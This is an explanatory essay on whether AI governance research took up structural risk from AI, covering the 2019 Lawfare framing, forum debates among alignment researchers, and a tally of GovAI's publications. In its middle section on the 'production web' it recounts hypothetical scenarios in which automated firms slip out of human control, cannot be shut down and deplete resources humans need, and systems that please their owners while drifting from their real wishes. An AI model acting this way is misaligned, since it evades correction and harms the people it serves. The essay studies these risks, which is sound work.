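# Did AI governance research take up structural risk?

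## What is structural risk from AI?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises because AI changes people's incentives and surroundings, or because existing incentives push people to use AI dangerously. It can lead to harm even if nobody uses AI maliciously and no system malfunctions. For example, advances in AI could make a nuclear power doubt that its submarines can still hide, which would move it closer to striking first. Workers could also lose bargaining power as software takes over their jobs at one firm after another.

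Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. But a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still destabilise a nuclear balance or eliminate most jobs in a labour market. Alignment researchers have often treated such risks as a matter for AI governance research, which studies the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. How far governance researchers took up structural risk depends a good deal on what counts as structural, and people who use the term disagree about that.

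### Misuse, accidents and what they leave out

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They began with the two kinds of risk that AI policy discussion already recognised, misuse and accidents. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by forging a video to disrupt an election. People concerned about this discuss how to keep dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them, for example by reviewing research before publication. An accident is when an AI system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Efforts to prevent accidents focus on making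 systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new circumstances.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both approaches focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policies then target that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit. But a technology may have done its damage much earlier, by making a risky choice attractive to everyone who faced it.

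They tell the difference by asking whether the harm would have been much less likely if any one actor had behaved better. If a change of heart in a malicious user, or more care from an engineer, would have substantially reduced the risk, the misuse or accident view fits. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the situation. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, turned the test into a definition. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

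The 2019 article's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known reading, associated with the historian A. J. P. Taylor, interlocking train schedules forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In the National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, the core of the argument is that nobody could halt a plan in motion without unravelling it and losing a chance that might not return. The test can be applied by imagining a more patient Russian general staff. Planners in Germany and elsewhere would still have known that a few days' delay could cost them the opening of the war. The trains ran as intended, and the pressure came from the rapid mobilisation they made possible.

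Historians still argue about whether this is what happened, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how widely they disagree. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy. He argues that the continental governments gave strikingly little thought to the terms of a settlement, and that in any case the danger of war was what would have pushed them to compromise, so mobilising and bargaining were never separate processes. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia. If Copeland is right, a different government in Berlin might have meant no war that summer, and the standard example of structural risk fails the test for it. The dispute does not affect the more modest point that a technology can narrow the choices of everyone who relies on it, even when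 it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

### Two directions of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described AI as both shaping its surroundings and being shaped by them. Their fullest example of AI changing its surroundings is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to hit back. AI could weaken that confidence by helping a rival collect and process data well enough to track missiles, submarines and command systems that were once safe. A state that fears for its arsenal would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would thus have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and said its plausibility remained to be seen. They applied the same reasoning to cyber operations, where AI that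 helps attackers more than defenders would give states more reason to break into each other's networks first.

They also gave three examples from outside security. AI might produce monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies. It might displace workers by making it more attractive to replace them with capital, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to gather and sell.

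In the other direction, existing pressures make AI dangerous. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but federal investigators then announced that the sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact and that the car's automatic braking was disabled (Fortune, 2018). Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who built their argument on this case, wrote that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

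*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, came out after the article and complicates it. The board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle. The design left emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at her phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, both of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

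The car's perception system did fail, and an attentive operator might have prevented this death, so by the strict one-actor test the crash looks like an accident. The structural account better explains why a company put that car on the road with so little to stop a software error from killing a pedestrian. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, took much the same view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). But the board's list of causes covers one firm's habits and one state's regulators, and it doesn't include market rivalry, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account relies on heavily.

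The pressure is harder to relieve between states because no authority above governments can change the incentives of every army at once, as a regulator can for every car company in a country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed.

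### A category or a way of looking?

Other researchers picked up the term within months, and most used it to name a category of risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, limited accidents to technical failures and misuse to direct misapplication, leaving structural risk to cover everything else. By 2022 the three categories could be listed without argument. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, lists "accident, misuse, and structural risks" with a reference for each. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, had written mainly about a structural *perspective*, and their Uber example is an accident viewed from that perspective.

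Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that structure is first of all a lens, a way to examine any risk by asking how incentives contribute to it. One can ask how much incentives matter to a given risk, or how far the risk would fall if somebody changed them. But because the lens applies to any risk, in their view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss) is structural.

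They still found two groupings useful, which match the two directions in the 2019 article: AI risks with structural causes, and "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes. Both groupings overlap with accidents and misuse. If academic incentives lead researchers to release a language model and somebody then uses it to spread misinformation, the harm has both a structural cause and a malicious user. Other cases involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as people handing control to AI systems bit by bit because anyone who refuses falls behind economically or militarily. In a later comment under the post, Clarke was less keen on the scheme. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and he now thought that sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame was an unnecessary abstraction.

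David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the other two categories, accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argued, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended harm.

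Much of the disagreement in the replies was about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, answered that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no one in particular was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep some way to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does what they never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that a catastrophe must involve somebody who wants it. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. In the post, he bases his larger claim, that incentives cause most of the danger, on the climate analogy and on an expectation about how companies treat any unregulated technology with large side effects. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis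 but not yet an established finding.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, made the most elaborate attempt to put the category in order. Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute, a research group, kept Clarke's two groupings under new names and added a third:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing norms and pressures that make AI more dangerous. Kilian's example is the custom of releasing software openly, which can spread an unsafe model before anyone has tested it properly.
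- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology, as when content-selection algorithms on social media shift what people believe.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** join the two. Companies hurry to keep up with competitors, governments worried about security put in public money, and the money speeds up the companies.

Kilian conceded that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and held that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. But if nearly every risk is structural, nearly every paper on AI risk is about structural risk, and by definition the topic can't have been neglected. Asking whether it was neglected therefore requires a narrower category. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that writers can reserve "structural" for risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept vague boundaries.

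### Competitive and slow structural risk

Even with that restriction, the category includes two very different kinds of harm. Competitive structural risk comes from rivalry between identifiable actors, as when companies cut back on safety to win a race or states lose a secure nuclear deterrent. Slow structural risk builds up over years through many separate decisions, as when people lose economic and political influence.

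The 2019 article gives examples of both competitive and slow risks without separating them. Nuclear escalation, cyber conflict and autonomous weapons are competitive, and so is the Uber crash as the article describes it. Monopoly, labour displacement and erosion of privacy are slow. The article discusses the nuclear case for a paragraph but covers all three slow risks in one sentence.

Competition contributes to slow risk as well. A firm may replace its clerks with software because its rivals have. But competitive risk involves parties that can be identified and can negotiate. Two nuclear powers can sign a treaty, and a few leading AI companies could in principle agree on a safety standard. Slow risk comes from many separate decisions, such as those of all the employers who will decide next year whether to hire a person. These employers can't all negotiate with one another, and no single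 decision looks like a crisis. Mathematical models of AI races therefore apply to competitive risk, while slow risk is the subject of gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their part in each.

Dafoe's own later work covers both diffuse harms and competition, and it shows that the term "structural risk" tends to be used for competition. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019), a set of slides, lists both "diffuse harms and benefits" and "competitive incentives" as structural sources of risk. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), a handbook chapter, warns that a declining labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) could erode the relative equality on which democracy rests. But when the chapter sets out the main clusters of risk, it uses "structural risk" for a race for advanced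 AI in which the parties cut corners on safety. It then widens the idea to anything of value that people might trade away for a competitive advantage, including privacy and equality. The race then becomes a slow process in which, in the long run, competition itself selects what kind of future humanity gets.

More recent official language leans towards slow-moving risks instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". The systemic risks section has one chapter on labour markets and one on human autonomy, and neither is about races or deterrence.

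Whether AI governance research took up structural risk therefore depends on which definition is used. A field that worked hard on races and deterrence but hardly addressed wages or political influence would have taken up structural risk in Dafoe's 2022 usage, but not under the 2026 headings.

### The field in early 2022

The phrase "AI governance" is also broad. Dafoe's chapter uses it for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and for the hope that these lead to good decisions. By that definition, a lawyer working on algorithmic bias belongs to the field. The research community that discussed structural risk was much smaller and focused mainly on advanced AI. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title as the chapter, describes the subject as how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems.

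In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) guessed in about January 2022 that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. A commenter pointed out that several organisations on Clarke's list, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, employed very few people with that motive. Not all of the 60 were researchers in the ordinary sense, since Clarke's survey of the field ranged from high-level strategy to policy drafting, advocacy and recruitment. The number free to study any one risk must have been very small.

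Counting researchers by motive also leaves some out. Clarke's 60 would not have included an economist who studied automation because wages matter now, however relevant the work. Yet when Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that social scientists were slow to pay attention to AI, they named economics as the main source of exceptions. Universities could therefore have been producing plenty of research on a slow structural risk even if few of the people who named that risk were studying it.

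## Who said that structural risk was a matter for governance research?

The belief that alignment researchers left structural risk to governance researchers comes from a handful of talks, forum posts and comment threads, most of them from 2018 to 2021. Few of these come close to assigning the subject to governance researchers. Usually a researcher was explaining what he himself worked on, and readers later inferred a sharper division between the two fields than he had described. Rohin Shah came closest to handing the subject over. Andrew Critch, another technical researcher, argued at length that alignment researchers should not do so. Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher, had already claimed most of it for his field in 2018.

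### Christiano's three branches

*AI alignment landscape* (2019) presents the main slide from a talk Paul Christiano gave at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the goal of "making AI go well" into three branches. The first, alignment, means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. The second, competence, means making the system good at what it tries to do. The third is coping with the impacts of AI. Most structural risk belongs in the third branch, since it can remain when systems are both aligned and competent.

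Christiano highlighted some of the boxes on the slide and said only that he spent most of his time on them. He didn't say who should work on the others or suggest that they mattered less.

Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, commented on Christiano's post that he expected coping with AI's impacts to take extra work, "though it may not be technical". He also noticed that strategy and policy work appeared in two places on the slide. Some of it would help society handle the impacts of AI, and the rest would help developers pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. So a governance researcher could do what the slide called for by spending a whole career persuading companies to pay for safety, without working on wages or political influence.

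About a year later, a newcomer to the field adapted Christiano's slide for an overview on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The newcomer wrote that coping with impacts would largely come under "policy" or "governance", called good governance critical, and then set that branch of the slide aside as mostly outside the scope of the discussion. This account is a reconstruction. Christiano had drawn the branch, but the newcomer assigned it to another field, while wondering in the overview what Christiano would think of other parts of the adaptation.

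Shah replied with feedback, which the newcomer added to the overview on 30 December 2020. He believed that he and Christiano held similar views, and he set them out in four steps:

- Aligning one system with one person doesn't guarantee that AI goes well.
- It is, however, a crisp technical problem that researchers can work on in advance, without having to predict what governments will do or how public attitudes will change.
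- A solution would also help where many people and many systems are involved. Anyone who wants a fair outcome, for instance, would benefit from a system that aims at what people mean by fairness.
- Whatever was left over seemed "better handled by existing institutions like governments, courts, police, antitrust" than by technical research. Since his own advantage lay in technical work, that was what he should do.

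Shah added that the leftover problems were obviously important and that he was very supportive of the people who worked on them, typically "under the banner of AI governance".

This is the closest thing to an explicit assignment in these exchanges, but it mainly explains Shah's own choice of work. Shah expects courts and antitrust authorities to handle the problems, and is glad that governance researchers are thinking about them. If existing institutions can cope, the researchers have no special reason to hurry, and Shah doesn't ask anyone to find out whether those institutions can.

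### Critch's case against the handover

Critch had been making a different argument since May 2020, when he and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI described the report in its announcement (2020) as an attempt to explain how 29 directions in AI research bear on existential risk. ARCHES also introduced "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence that would probably arrive earlier and still be enough to threaten humanity's existence.

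Critch and Krueger treated alignment as the special case of delegation in which one person hands a task to one AI system. They thought most of the difficulty would come when many people delegate to many systems, because systems that each serve their own user well can still harm everyone through their interactions. Their list of risk factors included unsafe development races, which are a competitive structural risk. It also included two slow structural risks: economic displacement, in which AI systems hold so much economic power that people can no longer bid for what they value, and enfeeblement, in which people grow physically or mentally weaker because machines act for them. Two technical researchers had therefore put structural risk on a technical agenda at about the time others were classifying it as a governance topic.

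Later in 2020, Critch scored ten existing research areas, each out of 10, on how much they would help to reduce existential risk from AI. He gave a 1 to both preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. He gave a 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions, and an 8 to both interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and accountability.

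The low marks rest on Critch's assumption that a company deploys a system once it is reliable enough for the company's own purposes. If so, research that improves reliability mostly brings the release date forward and leaves the released system no safer than it would have been. Christiano doubted this. He wrote that if a company instead deployed when the sum of a system's reliability and speed passed some threshold, an advance in reliability would lead to slower, more reliable systems. Critch answered that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on actual releases.

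Critch gave the high marks because he thought that technical researchers could do most good by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A government can hardly require a company to make its systems fair or accountable until somebody has shown that it can be done. On this view, leaving structural risk entirely to governance researchers would fail, because governance depends on technical work that alignment researchers weren't doing. A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company disagreed. Regulators of such equipment already demand a paper trail for every step of development, audit it, and can keep a product off the market. The commenter saw no technical obstacle to regulating powerful AI systems the same way.

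Christiano accepted that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI. He thought the remedy for some of them was to improve the relevant institutions directly, which he called one of the most important things anyone could do to make the world better. But he expected this work mostly not to look like AI research, and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people for it, though he didn't say who was. That is a view about who should do the work, which goes further than marking his own choice of work on the slide.

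### The production web

Several readers asked Critch what he was afraid of, and in 2021 he answered with a set of stories. In the main one, new software automates management. Companies that adopt it make faster and more inventive deals, and the others lose out. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Robot factories that can build almost anything join them, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all human workers. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, but even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

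By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive. Critch called this network of companies the "production web".

He then told the story again with engineering automated before management, and once more with banks that adapt in time, but the ending stays the same. He called such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it reaches its result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example was a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It may be easier to stop one of them from going by changing the whole group's mind than by changing that person's. Competitive pressure works similarly among the automated firms, because it removes any firm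 that slows down. Critch connected this with the 2019 idea of structural risk, and said he thought existential disaster was most likely to come from problems other than misalignment between a single system and its users.

Rivalry drives the production web, but the story doesn't resemble an arms race because there are many rivals and each step is small. It describes an extreme case of slow structural risk, and was one of the most detailed accounts of such a risk that a technical researcher had written at the time.

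Christiano did not believe that the firms in the story were aligned. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate everything, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who would presumably want to survive. If oxygen ran short, an aligned chief executive would try to secure some, and would have explained the danger to the board long before that. He asked, "How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear", if every machine involved has that goal?

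Critch feared that firms interested only in growth would outcompete those that spend something on human welfare. Christiano's second reply was that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99 per cent, an owner who saves 95 per cent will lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown ten thousandfold. On the simplest model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the share of returns that its owner saves, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his case. Taxes already move far more than that from high savers to low savers. If competition did destroy human values, he thought war and insecure property rights were the more likely causes, and that people should be discussing treaties to prevent them.

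Critch answered by describing how the boards lose control through a series of their own choices. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act with fewer of them. It may warn the board that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

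Some of the dispute was about what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding up, because a number like 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano considered a system simply misaligned if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and he saw this as a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. A commenter suggested that the two differed over how hard it is to check on a system. On this view, a company that skips a check a small team could do in a couple of days has made a bargaining mistake, but if the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the technical problem was never solved.

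Another participant doubted that governments would do nothing. The participant argued that a few governments could force a slowdown, since the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and that AI advisers that didn't lie to them would warn them in time. Critch replied that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a single takeover of the world. He didn't explain how he reached either number.

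Christiano made the stronger argument about economics. Critch had suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for a concrete case, and asked why American and Chinese widget makers would share their know-how when a firm that gave it away would lose money to one that sold it. Critch answered that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would address the confusions in a new post. But his account of the boards doesn't depend on this claim, because it assumes only that systems are somewhat less than perfectly aligned and that competitors can't agree to slow down, both of which are easy to imagine.

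Shah, who also commented on this debate, thought that the story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would not be very plausible if people solved either one. He guessed that technical researchers would on balance do more good by working on alignment in Christiano's sense, but he thought that the difference mattered little compared with which of the two topics a given person found more interesting.

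Critch wanted newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation, but he repeatedly denied that he wanted Christiano or Shah to give up alignment. He had in mind technical work as well as talking to governments, and he hoped to see more crossovers like Dafoe's research with DeepMind on cooperative AI. He worried that people in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of the work on processes like the production web, at least among researchers concerned with existential risk. He wrote that almost all the technical people in that community worked on alignment and almost none on coordination, and he expected this neglect to last at least another three to five years. If he was right, technical researchers and those in the humanities and social sciences had already divided the work this way by 2021, whether or not anybody had proposed it.

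### What governance researchers took on

Governance researchers took on structural risk willingly. In the first public version of his research agenda for AI governance, dated August 2018, more than a year before Christiano's slide, Dafoe left the technical questions to AI safety and assigned institutions to governance. He wrote that the right institutions could let society radically reduce the extreme risks of AI, and plausibly eliminate them, but that without such institutions it might take a technical miracle to come through safely.

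The agenda included slow structural risk from the start. Its abstract begins the list of risks with labour displacement, inequality and "an oligopolistic global market structure". Dafoe then named four sources of catastrophe. He called three acute: totalitarian rule made robust by surveillance and automated force, war between great powers, and superhuman AI that people have failed to align. The fourth, which could follow even if humanity escaped the other three, was "systematic value erosion from competition", the repeated trading away of values for competitive advantage. His 2022 handbook chapter also describes this mechanism, and the production web is a story about it.

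But the agenda leans towards rivalry between states. Dafoe introduced the questions about international security with the words "potentially most importantly" and gave them about seven pages, much of that on races and how to avoid or end them. Inequality, job displacement and redistribution have a section of about two pages, and inequality comes up again briefly under forms of government. To motivate the whole field, he asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, which is too soon for people to lose influence gradually over decades.

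Dafoe also declined to rank the topics. He warned readers to expect "no single focus" and told researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and that suited their own skills and interests. He considered a question more tractable if someone could study it in isolation or reduce it to matters of fact, and more neglected if it fell outside the traditional research communities. One of those communities already studied wages, and value erosion is hard to study in isolation, so a student who followed this advice carefully could well have passed over both. If all else failed, his rule of thumb was to begin with whatever question grabbed you most "and start furiously working".

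By 2020 Dafoe was arguing openly for more breadth. In his essay of that year he described three perspectives on advanced AI:

- **The superintelligence perspective** centres on one or a few machine agents far more capable than any human.
- **The ecology perspective** replaces them with a varied population of systems, services and companies that together outperform people. In one version, humans lose their economic place to machines without any single moment of takeover.
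- **The general-purpose technology perspective** compares AI to steam power or electricity. Even mundane systems could then reduce labour's share of income, make repression cheaper or unsettle nuclear deterrence.

He thought that people worried about existential risk tended to favour the superintelligence perspective, because it offers the most concrete and direct way for humans to lose all their power. For them, it makes sense to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build a superintelligence. The ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives make structural risks easier to see. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change without any obvious culprit. Harms like these, he wrote, may be diffuse, delayed and "hard to contract over", so the people affected can't easily make a deal to avoid them.

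Dafoe argued that AI's social effects can make a catastrophe more likely even when they are not catastrophic themselves. He compared them to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy. One of his examples was a world that becomes more unequal, less democratic and "inhospitable to human labor", perhaps ending in a permanent global tyranny. Another was value erosion, for which he cited earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, as well as Christiano's idea of "greedy patterns". Christiano had therefore helped to describe the problem that he later seemed, in his slide, to pass on to others.

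The two communities were close in other ways. When introducing Christiano, the host of AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI risk, mentioned that he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Dafoe had written the 2018 agenda. Any division of labour between the communities was among colleagues who could read each other's drafts.

Dafoe concluded in 2020 that the field needed a broad and diverse portfolio, and compared his ideal to a metropolis connected to computer science, social science and policymaking. He also said that nobody should blindly fund every problem in social science, but again left the order of priorities open. The only problem he worked through at length was the international control of AI, which is a problem of competitive structural risk and which he called one of the most important in the field. He predicted that any detailed plan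 for it written years ahead would almost certainly fail. He also estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as trained people, contacts and credibility. A field that works this way can accept responsibility for a risk long before it has published much about it.

One reader of the essay challenged the idea of value erosion, arguing that competition often improves safety because parents pay extra for safe baby products and drivers for safe cars. Where it doesn't, the reader said, this is usually because the harm falls on third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant safety beyond whatever helps a firm win. He defined competitive pressure as the slope of the curve relating a competitor's chance of winning to its investment, with the rival's investment held fixed. The curve is flat if one side is far ahead, because extra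 effort changes little, but if the two are level, a little more effort can decide the contest, so each puts more into winning and less into everything else it values.

This can happen even if the risks fall only on the competitors. Dafoe's example was an auction in which every bidder pays but only one gets the prize, and the bidders together waste resources trying to win it. The reply makes value erosion more precise by modeling it as a contest, but that model explains a race between two laboratories better than the spread of automation through thousands of firms that aren't competing for a single prize.

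Another reader asked what planning for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence had in common with policies to protect equality as AI spreads through the economy. The reader guessed that AI governance might just mean "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk". A commenter who had been defending the broad category called this a great first guess and "basically my favourite definition", but admitted that negative definitions aren't very satisfactory. The commenter then offered a fuller definition, with a descriptive part about the incentives of those who develop and use AI and a normative part about how to manage the transition.

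Under the negative definition, slow structural risk counts as a governance problem even if nobody has assigned it or agreed to work on it. The reader doubted that anyone could learn much about inequality from the history of nuclear weapons. The commenter agreed that someone planning for a superintelligence project shouldn't start by studying how AI affects inequality, and expected the field to divide into specialties as it grew.

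## What did AI governance researchers publish from 2018 to 2025?

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe included most of structural risk in AI governance research, but the agenda only set out questions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded, lists its publications in its annual reports, and these lists are the best record of what researchers went on to write. GovAI began at the University of Oxford and became an independent non-profit in 2021. It had five full-time researchers in 2018 and 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

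The focus of AI governance research changed between 2021 and 2023. Before that, the largest identifiable group of publications dealt with relations between states. Since then, more than half have dealt with AI chips or with how to test and regulate AI models, especially the most capable ones, known as frontier AI. Economics, the subject closest to slow structural risk, has made up roughly a tenth of publications in both periods.

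### Counting GovAI's publications

The table below covers the works that GovAI listed as its main research in each annual report. It leaves out opinion articles, blog posts, talks and submissions to governments, and also the separate lists of work by affiliated researchers. The coding rule has three parts:

- Each work counts once, in the first report that lists it, because GovAI often listed a paper as a draft and again when a journal published it.
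- Each work has one subject, which comes from its title and from GovAI's summary if there is one.
- A work that falls between economics and another subject counts as economics, so that the table doesn't understate the research closest to slow structural risk.

| Report | States and international order | AI models: safety, misuse, regulation | Compute | AI agents | Economics | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
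| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 2020 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 37 |
| 2024 (new titles only) | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 2025 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| **Total** | **24** | **40** | **13** | **9** | **16** | **38** | **140** |

The count leaves out 2022 because it does not include GovAI's *Annual Report 2022*. The 2018 list covers only the year's biggest pieces. "Compute" means computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. "Other" includes opinion surveys, research ethics and cooperative AI, which is the study of how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate.

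GovAI's 2021 report illustrates the rule. It listed 24 main publications. Seven were on international relations, and an eighth belongs with them, a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. Two of the eight were already in the 2020 list, so the table includes six. Another four of the 24 were on economics.

Relations between states account for 32 per cent of the titles in the first four reports and 8 per cent in the last three. AI models and compute together rise from 9 per cent to 55. Economics falls from 13 per cent to 10, though its share would be 9 per cent in both periods if the three most doubtful titles in that column were classified elsewhere. Work on frontier AI therefore mostly replaced work on international relations and the miscellaneous work under "other", while economics remained a small part of GovAI's research.

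The economics research also depended on very few people. Each of the 13 economics titles from 2021 onwards lists Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, or Sam Manning as an author. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Manning was its first staff researcher to concentrate on the effects of automating labour, a topic it expected to become more important. GovAI hired him about five years after Dafoe's agenda put labour displacement first in its list of risks.

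A count of titles is only a rough measure. A doctoral thesis counts as much as a short comment, and from 2023 the lists include many large collaborations with only one or two authors from GovAI. The table also omits shorter pieces, which lean more towards economics in some years. In 2025, for example, four of the eight "other outputs" that GovAI listed were about jobs or how to share the wealth that AI creates.

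Slow structural risk was more prominent in GovAI's seminars than in its publications. Of the nine public seminars it listed for 2020 and 2021, six were about growth, work, inequality or the political effects of technological change, with speakers such as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz. Researchers at GovAI evidently knew about the subject and thought it worth presenting, but apart from Korinek and his co-authors, most of them wrote about other subjects.

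The table also omits the article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk, because GovAI filed it in 2019 under "Op-Eds & other Public Work". Few of the 140 titles suggest a study of people gradually losing influence. The most likely are *AI's Economic Peril*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, and Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, both from 2023. An earlier candidate is *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, which predates the term "structural risk" but is close to the structural perspective. They objected to research that looks only for discrete hazards that might destroy humanity. They wanted more research on what makes societies vulnerable, and thought that undramatic catastrophes of this kind might be the more common problem.

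### China and relations between states

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) was one of GovAI's first widely noticed reports. According to GovAI's summary, Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and related its policies to what AI development needs, such as hardware, data and talented scientists. He built an index to measure any country's potential in AI and used it to assess China's. He also discussed what China's ambitions might mean for safety, national security, economic development and how the state governs society.

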